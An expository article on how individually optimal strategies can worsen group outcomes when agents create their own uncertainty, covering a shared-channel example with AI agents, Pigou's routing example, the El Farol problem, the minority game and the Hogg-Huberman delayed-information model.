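# How individually optimal strategies can worsen population outcomes when agents create their own uncertainty

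## What it means for agents to create the uncertainty they face

In many systems, each participant most needs to predict the combined result of everyone's actions. A driver choosing between two roads wants to know how many others will pick each one, and a trader wants to know the price that everyone's orders will produce. Anyone who acts on a prediction of this result also changes it. Economists, physicists and computer scientists study these systems partly because strategies that benefit each participant individually can leave the group worse off, sometimes by making the combined result harder to predict.

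Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, describes a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel. In each round, every device decides whether to transmit or hold back. Each device has data on how many devices transmitted in recent rounds, but not on the channel's capacity or the number of other devices. Johnson's experiments used seven AI agents and capacities from one to six. With a capacity of four, if four or fewer devices transmit, each of them scores +1 and each device that held back scores −1. If five or more transmit, the channel overloads and the scores reverse. The better choice for each device therefore depends on what the other six do.

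Researchers often study how such a group behaves with an agent-based model, a simulation that specifies each agent's decision rule and computes what the population does as a result. An agent can be a device, a driver, a bank or anything else with a rule. The rule may be as loose as seeking greater utility or as exact as cutting prices by 5% whenever stock exceeds a target. Some runs settle down, while others keep changing for as long as the agents keep adjusting. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer treat each run as a small proof that its starting states and rules are sufficient to produce its outcome. A run doesn't show that real devices or traders follow those rules, so a result that holds under many variations of the rules deserves more trust than one that appears under a single set.

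A population outcome is the measured result for the whole group. In the ward, we could measure the overload rate (the share of rounds in which demand exceeds capacity), the number of messages that get through, or the number of devices that score +1. One of these can improve while another worsens, so anyone who claims that a population does badly has to say which measure they mean.

Suppose four devices are transmitting and a fifth joins them. The fifth scores −1 in the overload, the same as it would have scored by holding back. The other four drop from +1 to −1, while the two devices still holding back rise from −1 to +1, so the number of winners falls from four to two. The fifth device's effect on the others is an externality, because its own payoff doesn't include that effect. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general pattern among AI agents "competitive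 resource overreach", in which demands that are rational for each agent together exceed the limit of a shared resource.

### Uncertainty from outside and from inside

A lightning storm may disrupt the ward's radio signal. Uncertainty about the storm is exogenous because the agents do not influence the storm. Uncertainty about demand for the channel is endogenous because the agents' own actions produce that demand. *Endogenous Uncertainty and Market Volatility* (Kurz and Motolese, 2000) uses "endogenous uncertainty" for the part of economic risk that agents' beliefs and actions propagate within the economy.

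In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compare uncertainty that comes from outside to roulette, and uncertainty that agents create to poker. Bets do not move a roulette wheel, so a gambler can learn its odds from past spins. In poker, the outcome depends on what the other players do. Weather forecasting is like roulette, since forecasts do not change the weather. Danielsson and Shin give two conditions for risk that feeds on itself: individuals react to their environment, and their actions affect that environment. Devices that study recent demand before choosing meet both conditions. Devices that flip coins and ignore past demand meet only the second, so they make demand uncertain, but that uncertainty cannot feed on itself.

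This distinction is independent of a better-known one. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, trace the three situations behind Knight's terms. The odds of dice follow from general principles, and the odds in life insurance come from long observation of similar cases. A one-off business decision has no odds because there is no valid way to group it with other cases.

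Knight's distinction concerns whether anyone can know the odds, whereas "endogenous" describes where the outcome comes from. Seven devices flipping coins of known bias create endogenous uncertainty with odds as exact as those of dice. A natural disaster without precedent is exogenous, and its odds may be impossible to know. Still, endogenous uncertainty can become more like Knight's unmeasurable kind. Statistics on past demand reflect the rules agents followed at the time, so once agents change their rules in response to those statistics, past rounds are a poor guide to future ones. Danielsson and Shin accept that treating market uncertainty as exogenous does little harm in calm periods, but object that it fails in a crisis, when risk management has to work.

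### Three meanings of "individually optimal"

Writers who warn that individually optimal behaviour harms a group mean different things by "optimal". They may mean a best response to what others are doing now, a strategy that is part of a Nash equilibrium, or the best rule against a fixed baseline population. Depending on the definition, different actions can be optimal in the same situation.

A best response is the action or rule that gives an agent the best outcome, given what the others do. On a channel built for four simultaneous messages, a device's best response is to transmit if three others are transmitting and to hold back if five are. A best response can stop being best when several agents act on it at once. If three devices are transmitting and four are idle, each idle device does best to transmit, but if all four start at once, the seven messages exceed the channel's capacity.

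In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. This stability does not guarantee a good outcome for the population. On the ward, it is an equilibrium for exactly four devices to transmit, which produces four winners. It is also an equilibrium for exactly five to transmit, because a device that drops out still scores −1 and a device that joins loses its +1. But five transmitting devices overload the channel in every round, and only two devices win. More generally, De Martino and Marsili note in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* that Nash equilibria usually differ from the states that maximise total utility.

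A designer can find the best rule against a fixed baseline by testing new rules on one device while the others carry on as before. Suppose there are seven devices, and the other six each transmit independently with probability 4/7. A device that always transmits wins when at most three of the six transmit, which happens in 51% of rounds. A device that always holds back wins in 19%, and one that transmits with the same probability as the rest wins in 38%. Always transmitting is therefore the best rule in this test, but if all seven devices adopt it, they all transmit and lose in every round. The test result was correct for a device whose six neighbors transmit with probability 4/7, but once every device adopts the rule, those neighbors always transmit.

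The outcome depends partly on whether the devices switch together or one at a time. A second device that switches while the remaining five keep flipping coins still gains, winning 37% of rounds by always transmitting and 29% by always holding back. A third would win only 21% by transmitting and 43% by holding back. Devices that adopt the rule one at a time, and check the current population first, would therefore stop at two. The complete collapse requires them to switch together, as they might after a common software update, or to keep relying on a test whose baseline no longer applies.

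A fairly close parallel from financial history is portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits an investor's losses by selling as the price falls. Danielsson and Shin note that one small trader following the rule has little or no effect on the market. By 1987, formal portfolio insurance programs covered around $100 billion, about 3% of the market's value. In the days before the crash of Monday, October 19, the hedging models implied roughly $12 billion of sales, but only about $4 billion took place, which left a large backlog when trading opened that Monday. Danielsson and Shin think the 3% figure understates the selling pressure, because many investors followed similar rules informally.

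Capable agents may overlook their own effect on the price because each agent's trades are a negligible part of the total. Economists often assume that agents therefore treat the price as given, which is called price-taking. De Martino and Marsili point out that the price still depends on everyone's choices. An error that is tiny for each agent adds up when all the agents make it in the same direction.

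Individual success can also conflict with group success in evolutionary models, which rank agents by how well they do compared with others. *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (2010) reports that, in a simulation of two populations that bargain, learn and evolve, the individually fittest agents can lower the fitness of their whole population.

### A wrong average: Pigou's two roads

Individually optimal choices can leave a group worse off in two ways, and the simpler one involves no uncertainty. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Commuters can choose a wide road that always takes one hour or a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster unless everyone uses it. So every driver chooses it, x equals 1, and the average journey takes one hour.

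A planner could reduce the average travel time by sending only half the drivers down the narrow road. If a fraction x takes that road, the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then still need an hour, but the other half need thirty minutes, so the average falls to 3/4 of an hour. Drivers who choose selfishly ignore the delay they cause others. Someone who joins the narrow road spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours to other drivers' journeys. A toll could make drivers take that delay into account.

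The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) recounts Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 on any road network where travel time rises linearly with traffic. The ratio has no upper limit with more steeply curved costs.

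Ratios for real networks seem to be well below these worst cases. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated a ratio of about 1.005 at median traffic for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, which is half a per cent above the optimum. They also cite a study of commuting students in Singapore that put an upper estimate between 1.11 and 1.22. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, so any serious loss must occur in between. But all of these figures compare a settled equilibrium with an optimum, so they don't measure the loss when traffic never settles.

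### Fluctuation: misses that change from round to round

In Pigou's equilibrium every driver expects a journey of one hour and gets one. The ward can go wrong differently, with demand that is right on average and wrong nearly every time. Write A for the number of devices that transmit, C for capacity and N for the number of devices. The average squared gap between demand and capacity splits exactly into two parts:

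E[(A − C)²] = (E[A] − C)² + Var(A)

The first term on the right is the error in the average. The variance, Var(A), measures how far demand swings around its average. It is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of every pair of agents. A covariance is positive when two agents tend to make the same choice. For systems with many resources, De Martino and Marsili similarly measure how unevenly agents load the resources on average and how much the loads fluctuate.

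Researchers commonly measure fluctuations against the independent-choice baseline, the result when each agent decides by its own coin flip with a fixed probability. Setting that probability to the capacity ratio, C/N, which is 4/7 for the ward, makes average demand equal to capacity. Each device then contributes a variance of 4/7 × 3/7, and the covariances are zero, so the total variance is 12/7, or 1.71. The channel overloads in 36% of rounds. If all seven devices instead follow one shared coin with the same bias, each still transmits with probability 4/7 and average demand is still four, but demand in any round is either seven or zero. The variance rises to 12 and the overload rate to 57%. Under Johnson's scoring, every device loses every round, because either all of them transmit into an overload or all of them leave the channel empty.

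The table adds three other arrangements, all calculated from the same scoring rule.

| How the seven devices choose | Mean demand | Variance | Expected squared miss | Overload rate | Average winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four always transmit, three never do | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Independent coins, probability 4/7 | 4 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 36% | 2.6 |
| Independent coins, probability 0.66 (an equilibrium) | 4.6 | 1.57 | 1.95 | 55% | 2.3 |
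| One shared coin, probability 4/7 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 57% | 0 |
| All always transmit | 7 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 0 |

When all the devices always transmit, the loss is as predictable as Pigou's, because the average number transmitting is too high but never fluctuates. With the shared coin, the whole loss comes from fluctuation, and only fluctuation is new uncertainty that the agents have created for themselves. The equilibrium at 0.66 combines both kinds of loss, and self-interest is what raises the average. If every device starts by transmitting with probability 4/7, each can gain by transmitting more often, but by the time none can gain any further, all seven win less often than they did at the start.

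The table also shows that a fixed division of the channel beats independent coins on every measure, so the coins are a baseline for comparison rather than an ideal. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, add that the best probability depends on the aim. A probability below C/N reduces overload but wastes capacity. With three agents and a capacity of one, a probability of 1/2 produces the most winners but overloads the system half the time, compared with 25.9% of the time at 1/3. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) therefore compares AI agents with independent choice at optimized probabilities.

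Agents' choices can be correlated to any degree between full independence and a single shared coin. Mori and Johnson show that if every pair among N agents has the same correlation ρ, the variance is the independent value multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.1 is hardly noticeable in any one pair, but it multiplies the variance by 1.6 among seven devices and by 10.9 among a hundred.

Mori and Johnson infer that correlation raises the risk of overload, which is true of a channel that carries four messages but not of every channel. If the channel carries only one message, seven devices that each send independently with probability 1/7 overload it in 26% of rounds. If the seven devices instead share one coin toss with the same probability, they overload it in only 14% of rounds, but each overload is much larger because all seven send at once. Higher variance around a correct average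 always increases the expected squared miss, but it can raise or lower the overload rate.

Agents' actions can become correlated without communication or copying if the agents all respond to the same thing. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, thousands of people walked across it at their own pace. Danielsson and Shin explain that the small sideways pushes of their steps should have cancelled out, but whenever the bridge moved, everyone on it adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement grew only slightly as they added people up to 156, then increased sharply when they added ten more. Agents on a shared channel respond to the record of past demand as the pedestrians responded to the bridge. Mori and Johnson argue that if agents all read the same recent rounds and reason about them alike, they will tend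 to transmit together and hold back together. Economists first studied this difficulty in the El Farol problem, a story about a crowded bar.

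## The El Farol problem and the minority game

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, used it for a thought experiment. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They do not talk to each other first, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Anyone who expects fewer than 60 goes, and anyone who expects more than 60 stays at home.

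No forecast can be right if everybody believes it. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, they all go and fill the bar, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. People also can't deduce the correct forecast, because it depends on which forecasts the others are using, and many different forecasts fit the attendance record. Kets points out in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that if attendance settles into a steady pattern, people must still differ from one another.

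Arthur thought that people in this position reason by induction. They keep several rough forecasting rules, act on whichever has worked best lately, and drop it when it stops working.

### Arthur's simulation

To see what such people would do, Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting rules, copied them many times and gave each of 100 simulated agents a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The rule "same as last week" forecasts 35, "same as two weeks ago" forecasts 22, and "same as five weeks ago" forecasts 76. A rule that mirrors last week's figure around 50 forecasts 65. An agent acting on the 35 or the 22 goes to the bar, while one acting on the 76 or the 65 stays at home. Each week, every agent follows its most accurate rule, learns the new attendance and updates the accuracy record of all its rules. After the rules are assigned,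 the simulation is deterministic.

Average attendance settled at 60 in every experiment, although weekly attendance kept varying. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because agents who expected a crowd based on an old cycle stayed home and broke it. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and 60% forecast fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. If 70% of the active rules forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come, so agents would switch to the more accurate rules forecasting about 30 and return to the bar. This correction fails if every available rule forecasts fewer than 60, because then all 100 agents go every week. Arthur also expected more intelligent rules to make no qualitative difference, but did not test this.

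*Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2003) showed that agents need no intelligence to produce an average attendance of about 60. A rule that assigns a random forecast between 0 and 100 to each attendance record will forecast fewer than 60 in 60 cases out of 101, so agents with such rules go about 59% of the time. Reducing the fluctuations around 60 is a harder test. If each of the 100 people independently goes with a probability of 0.6, the standard deviation of attendance is 4.9. Arthur did not report how the simulated agents compared with this baseline.

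Challet and colleagues also have agents judge their rules by whether they lead to the right decision, whereas Arthur's agents rank them by accuracy. Rewarding the decision makes more sense because, if 59 people come, a forecast of 61 is more accurate than a forecast of 5, even though only the forecast of 5 leads to the right decision.

### The minority game as an algorithm

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduces the El Farol problem to a choice between two sides, A and B, where the agents on the less crowded side win. The number of agents, N, is odd, so one side is always in the minority. Agents know which side won recent rounds but not by how much.

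1. At the start, each agent receives s strategies at random. A strategy is a table with one row for every possible record of the last m winners, and each row contains a choice, A or B. The number m is the agents' memory.
2. In each round, every agent looks up the last m winners in its highest-scoring strategy and makes the choice it finds there. A coin toss settles ties between strategies.
3. The side with fewer agents wins, and each agent on it gets a point.
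4. Every strategy that would have chosen the winning side gains a "virtual" point, whether or not its owner used it. The next round begins.

There are 2^m possible records, called histories, and therefore 2^(2^m) possible strategies. That makes 4 strategies for m = 1, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.

A game in which five agents each remember one round and hold two strategies is small enough to follow by hand. The four possible strategies are Repeat (choose the side that won last time), Switch (choose the side that lost), Always A and Always B. Suppose agent 1 holds Repeat and Always B, agent 2 holds Switch and Always A, agent 3 holds Repeat and Switch, agent 4 holds Always A and Always B, and agent 5 holds Switch and Always B. All scores start at zero, and the agents start with A as the previous winner.

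| Round | Last winner | Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Winner | Scores afterwards (Repeat, Switch, Always A, Always B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | A | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | B | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | B | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | B | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | A | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

In round 1 the strategies are tied, so the agents toss coins and happen to split almost evenly. Side A wins, and the two strategies that choose A after an A each gain a point. The history is the same in round 2, so every agent that owns one of those strategies uses it. Four agents choose A and lose to agent 5. The other two strategies each gain a point, so all four are tied again and the agents toss coins in round 3. Rounds 3 and 4 repeat the pattern on side B. After round 4 the game is back where it started, with A the last winner and all scores equal.

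With only five agents, this does little harm. The number choosing A has a variance of 1.25 over the four rounds, the same as if each agent chose by tossing a fair coin. Crowded rounds do much more harm in a large population.

### Variance and the number of histories per agent

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game with 101 agents holding two strategies each. For every memory length, they made 32 runs of 10,000 rounds and measured the standard deviation of the number of agents on one side, which averaged close to half. Large swings mean small minorities, and therefore few winners. If all 101 agents tossed coins, the standard deviation would be 5.0.

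With short memories, the agents did much worse than coin tossers. The standard deviation dropped below the coin-toss level at m = 5, reached its lowest point at m = 6, and then rose back towards 5.0 as memory grew. Savit and colleagues then varied the number of agents from 11 to 1,001. They found that the variance per agent depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. When plotted against this ratio, results for different memory lengths and population sizes fall on nearly the same curve.

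The curve is high on the left, dips, then rises to a long flat section on the right. On the left, where there are many agents per history, the standard deviation grows in proportion to N. With coin tosses it would grow only as the square root of N, so the population does worse relative to coin tossing as N increases. On the right, where histories greatly outnumber agents, the variance per agent approaches the coin-toss value of 1/4. Savit and colleagues first placed the minimum near a ratio of 0.5. For very large populations with two strategies per agent, De Martino and Marsili derive a minimum at 0.3374, or about three agents per history. The best population size is therefore about 24 for a memory of three rounds, 190 for six rounds and 3,000 for ten.

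The dip also marks the point where the winning side becomes partly predictable to the agents. Savit and colleagues found that with 101 agents and a memory of four rounds, A and B were equally likely to win after each of the 16 possible histories, and no agent won significantly more than half the time. The last five winning sides helped predict the next one, but the agents who had produced this pattern could remember only four. Their competition had removed only the information they could use. From m = 6 upwards, some usable information remained, and some agents won more than half their rounds.

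More capable agents are not always worse for the group. Challet and Zhang put agents with memories from 1 to 10 into one population of 1,001, and those with longer memories won more often, with little further gain above about six. In separate populations where everyone had the same memory, the swings were smaller with a memory of eight than with six, and smaller again with ten, so a longer memory helped both the agent and the group. But agents tended to do worse as the number of strategies each had rose from two to nine, because they switched more often to strategies that had just looked good. Making agents wait for a larger lead before switching could avoid some of this harm.

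### Crowds and anticrowds

The two-step pattern in the five-agent example also explains the large swings on the left of the curve, and Savit and colleagues describe it in large populations. The first time a history appears, the agents split almost evenly. If A wins, then the next time that history appears, any agent with at least one strategy that chooses A will use it. With two random strategies each, three quarters of the agents will choose A, since only a quarter hold two strategies that choose B. Among 101 agents, the number choosing A exceeds half by about 25, which is five times the standard deviation expected if each agent tossed a coin. Among 1,001 agents, the excess is about 250, or nearly sixteen times the corresponding standard deviation.

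Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, turned this into a formula in 2000. Every strategy has an exact opposite, which makes the other choice after every history. Agents using the same strategy move together as a crowd, and agents using its opposite form an "anticrowd" whose choices cancel theirs. Many of the possible strategies are near-copies of others, so Hart and colleagues kept a reduced set of 2^(m+1) strategies in which any two are either opposite or unrelated. This hardly changes the results of the game. If n agents use a strategy and n′ use its opposite, the variance is

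σ² = ¼ Σ (n − n′)²

where the sum runs over the 2^m pairs of opposites. In terms of the covariances introduced earlier, two agents in the same crowd have a positive covariance, and an agent in the crowd has a negative one with each agent in the anticrowd.

With a memory of two rounds, there are eight strategies in four pairs of opposites. Each agent draws two strategies at random and uses the one with the higher score, so it uses the top strategy unless it missed it in both draws. The chance of missing it twice is (7/8)², or 77%, so about 24 of 101 agents use it. An agent uses the bottom strategy only if it drew it twice, which has a probability of 1/64, so one or two agents use it. When memory is short, the top strategy's opposite is usually the bottom one, so a crowd of 24 faces an anticrowd of about two. Adding up the four pairs gives a variance of 209, more than eight times the coin-toss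 variance of 25.

This calculation slightly overstates the swings because it assumes that the most popular strategy is always paired with the least popular one. Hart and colleagues get a lower estimate by pairing strategies at random, and the swings in separate runs of the game tend to fall between the two estimates. The table gives both estimates for short memories, the simulation result around the minimum, and the range of two approximations for long memories.

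| Memory (m) | Agents per history (N = 101) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10.2 to 14.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 7.3 to 10.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.2 to 7.3 |
| 5 or 6 | 3.2 or 1.6 | below 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.8 to 4.9 |
| Coin tosses | | 5.0 |

Around the minimum, the number of strategies is close to the number of agents. The opposite of a popular strategy then tends to be popular too, so the two groups' choices largely cancel. With a very long memory, there are so many strategies that hardly any two agents use the same strategy or opposite ones. Each agent is then a crowd of one with no opposing crowd, and the formula gives N/4, the same as for coin tosses.

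Copying a successful agent removes the anticrowd. Challet and Zhang periodically replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best. When the copies were exact, the population filled with copies of one agent and the waste was enormous. When they sometimes gave a copy one new strategy, the swings became smaller than at the start.

### Agents that learn to follow or reject the last pattern

Agents in the standard game keep the strategies they receive at the start, which limits how well crowds and anticrowds can balance. *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) removes that limit by letting agents change how they play. All agents see the same prediction, which is the side that won the last time the current history occurred. Each agent follows this prediction with its own probability, p, and otherwise does the opposite. It gains a point when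 it wins and loses one when it doesn't. If its score falls below a set threshold, −4 in the main run, it draws a new p close to its old one and its score resets to zero.

The agents split into two groups, one that nearly always follows the last pattern and one that nearly always rejects it. Few stay in between, although one might expect them to spread out evenly, or to settle near p = 1/2 because no prediction is reliable. With 101 agents, the average time between changes of p was about twice as long as with coin tossing, and attendance varied less.

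Johnson and colleagues explain the split with three agents. If one always follows the prediction and another always rejects it, they are on opposite sides in every round. A cautious third agent, which tosses a coin, always loses because whichever side it joins becomes the majority. It therefore changes its p and eventually drifts towards an extreme. The other two each win half the time, and every round has one winner, which is the most the game allows. If all three toss coins, they choose the same side a quarter of the time, and nobody wins those rounds.

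An agent that follows the prediction with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance. This is 1/4 for an agent that tosses a fair coin and zero for one that always or never follows the prediction. If equal numbers of agents always and never followed it, their choices would cancel exactly in every round.

*Segregation in a competing and evolving population* (Hui, Lo and Johnson, 1999) reports further simulations in which the split appeared for every memory length, population size and step size tried. The paper approximates an agent's win rate as 1/2 − A·p(1 − p), where A is a positive number that shrinks as the population grows. Agents with p = 1/2 do worst, and even those with p = 0 or p = 1 do no better than break even. The split depends on all agents sharing one prediction. When each agent had its own fixed random strategy to follow or reject, longer memories made the agents' predictions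 unrelated and the split faded.

### Does the history have to be real?

*Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (Cavagna, 1998) tested whether the swings arise because agents respond to a record they produced themselves, as they do in all the games so far. In each round of the standard game, the computer showed every agent the same random history instead of the real one. With 101 agents, the variance was almost unchanged at every memory length, and it dipped at the same length as before. But when Cavagna gave each agent a different random history, the agents no longer coordinated at all and did exactly as well as coin tossers. Cavagna concluded that the agents must share the same information, whether or not it is true.

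This shows that agents can fall into crowds without studying their own past. It does not show that the uncertainty comes from outside, because the invented histories replace only the signal. The winning choice in each round and the scores of the strategies still depend on what the agents do. If most agents chose A the last time a given signal appeared, that signal now favors strategies that choose B, whether the signal is a real history or a random number. *Minority Game*, a mean-field analysis from 2002, reports that Savit answered Cavagna similarly, calling the dynamics of the two versions "fundamentally the same". It adds that agents still build up the same record of what happened after each signal. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* compares the signal to a sunspot, because it affects payoffs only through the agents' response to it.

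Later work found that real histories do change the size of the swings, in opposite directions on the two sides of the curve. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili looked at how often each history occurs. To the left of the minimum, both choices win equally often after every history, so all histories are about equally common, as they are when drawn at random. To the right, one choice tends to win after a given history, so some histories occur more often than others. The agents then face fewer histories in practice, which moves them back towards the minimum and makes their variance lower than it is with random histories.

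In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues also found a difference below a ratio of about 0.2, using up to 3,232 agents and 1,000 runs for each setting. Real histories gave a higher variance than random ones in this range, and the gap widened as the population grew. The researchers think earlier studies missed the effect because, with only 101 agents, it was smaller than the differences between runs.

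They attribute this to the reset shown in the five-agent table. When histories are real and the game is crowded, each history tends to appear exactly twice in every 2^(m+1) rounds, followed once by a win for A and once by a win for B. The scores are then equal again, and the agents are ready to form another crowd. Random histories don't follow this pattern, so gaps between scores can build up. Agents then keep the same strategy for longer and are less likely to switch together. In large crowded populations, the loop that Cavagna removed makes the loss worse, although it isn't the original cause.

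In the bar problem, the effect of using real rather than random histories depends on how close the average attendance produced by the agents' strategies is to the bar's capacity. Challet and colleagues simulated a bar with 60 seats, gave the agents strategies that led them to go half the time, and varied the number of agents. With about 120 agents, these strategies would bring 60 people on average. Near that number, real and random histories gave similar results, and average attendance was close to 60. But with a memory of two rounds, more agents regretted their choice than if everyone had decided at random. A small bias in the strategies towards going or staying at home reduced the swings in attendance.

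Further from that point, the agents could not fully correct for having too many or too few habitual visitors. De Martino and Marsili report that some real histories then become much more common than others. Random histories stay evenly mixed, and the two versions of the model give increasingly different results. For longer memories, even average attendance differed. It varied smoothly with the number of agents under random histories but rose to a peak and fell to a trough under real ones.

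Real information did the most harm in a game where agents knew exactly how many had chosen each side, rather than just which side had won. *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game* (2015) found that agents with this information coordinated best when they remembered two rounds, for any large population. They coordinated better with a shared random signal covering one round than with real attendance figures at any memory length.

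### When learning does worse than coin tosses

The crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium. De Martino and Marsili point out that the game has a great many equilibria, including one where everyone tosses a coin and others where agents stay on fixed sides in nearly equal numbers. Unlike Pigou's drivers, agents in a crowded minority game could gain by choosing differently, but they don't because they misjudge their strategies.

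Agents in the minority game ignore their own effect on the result, as price-takers in a market do. Suppose 50 agents choose A and 51 choose B, so that A wins. An agent who chose B gives a point to its unused strategy that said A. But if the agent had used that strategy, A would have had 51 agents and lost. Every agent therefore overrates the strategies it isn't using and keeps switching to them. This helps explain why extra strategies hurt, since each one is another option to overrate.

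De Martino and Marsili report that giving a small bonus to the strategy an agent has just used removes most of the harm. On the crowded side of the curve, even a tiny bonus lowers the variance substantially. If agents fully account for their own effect on the outcome, each settles on a single strategy, and the population reaches a Nash equilibrium with smaller swings than in the standard game. Under these conditions, giving agents more strategies improves the outcome.

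The size of the swings also depends on the strategies' starting scores. Large swings appear when agents begin with no preference between their strategies, because one result can then change many agents' choices at once. To the left of the minimum, the starting scores have a permanent effect on the game, and in a simplified version, swings were smaller when agents' initial preferences varied more.

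With two strategies per agent, Hart and colleagues' high estimate of the variance exceeds the coin-toss variance at about three agents per history, and their low estimate does so at about six. Learning agents therefore do worse than coin tossers if there are more than roughly three to six of them for each value of a shared signal, real or invented, and if they start without firm preferences and ignore their own effect on the result.

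## Late information and fast learning

In the minority game, agents learn which side won before they choose again, but on a computer network, figures on how busy each machine is often arrive late. Suppose programs can run on either of two machines and the first is less busy. Programs switch to it, and more keep switching after it has filled up because their figures are out of date. When newer figures arrive, too many programs switch to the second machine in turn.

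Huberman and Hogg put this into an equation in 1988, in a study of programs that compete for computing resources without a central controller. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) reports that Kephart and colleagues showed in 1989 that simulations agreed with the equation, and that Hogg and Huberman found a way for adaptive agents to remove the instability in 1991.

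### The Hogg-Huberman model

Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, describe the model for two resources. Let f be the share of agents using the first resource. The payoff from each resource depends on how many agents use it, and each agent's estimate of a payoff has a random error with standard deviation σ. Let P(f) be the probability that an agent comparing its two estimates prefers the first resource. Agents reconsider their choices at random moments, at an average rate α. If their information is τ old, the share changes according to

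df/dt = α[P(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

The share of agents using the first resource therefore moves towards the fraction that would have preferred it a time τ ago. If 50% use it now but 80% would prefer it based on the old figures, the share rises even if the resource is already crowded.

Whether the share settles depends on the delay and on the gain, g, which is the number of percentage points by which P falls when f rises by one point near the steady state. The gain is high when agents estimate payoffs accurately, because even a slight difference in payoff then sends nearly all of them to the same resource. A small deviation x from the steady state follows

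dx/dt = −α[x(t) + g·x(t − τ)]

The first term always shrinks the deviation. The second corrects the deviation as it was a time τ ago, so it pushes the wrong way if the share has crossed the steady state since then. If g is below 1, the first term is stronger and the steady state is stable at any delay. If g is above 1, it is stable only while

ατ < arccos(−1/g) / √(g² − 1)

| Gain | Longest stable delay, in average times between an agent's decisions |
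|---|---|
| 1 or less | any |
| 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.17 |

At the limit, the share starts to oscillate with a period of between two and four times the delay.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, the payoff is 4 + 7f − 5.333f² for the first resource and 7 − 3(1 − f) for the second, where f is the share of agents using the first. Both payoffs equal 6.25 when f is 75%, which is also the highest average payoff possible. With σ = 0.25, errors in the agents' estimates move the steady state to 70%. The gain there is about 3.4, so the steady state becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 0.57. When nearly all agents used data with a delay of 5, the share using the first resource moved chaotically.

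The chaos depends on the shape of the payoffs. If the delay is long compared with the time between decisions, the share is roughly P applied to the share one delay earlier. When P only falls as f rises, repeating this step leads either to a steady share or to alternation between two values. In the example, the first resource becomes more attractive as its first users arrive and less attractive once it is crowded. A share of 50% leads to about 97%, then almost 0%, then 50% again. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every length. Such a rule also has what mathematicians call Li-Yorke chaos, meaning that uncountably many starting points have paths that never settle into a cycle, and any two of these paths repeatedly come close together and separate again.

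Less accurate estimates can restore stability. If σ rises from 0.25 to 1 in the example, the gain falls to 0.7 and the steady state is stable at any delay. But only 62% of agents then use the first resource, instead of 70%, which lowers the average payoff from 6.23 to 6.13. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports a similar effect in a model of groups whose members decide whether to cooperate. Long delays and low uncertainty made its "opportunistic" agents oscillate, and either more uncertainty or more diversity among the agents could stabilise them at any delay.

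### Competing strategies and bursts of volatility

Hogg and Huberman's remedy was to let agents choose how to use information as well as which resource to use. Youssefmir and Huberman give agents 100 strategies, each with its own delay between 5 and 45. From time to time an agent picks a new strategy. The probability of picking a given strategy equals the share of the total payoff that its users currently earn. At the start, 99% of agents use the shortest delay. The share of agents using the first resource swings chaotically for a while and then settles.

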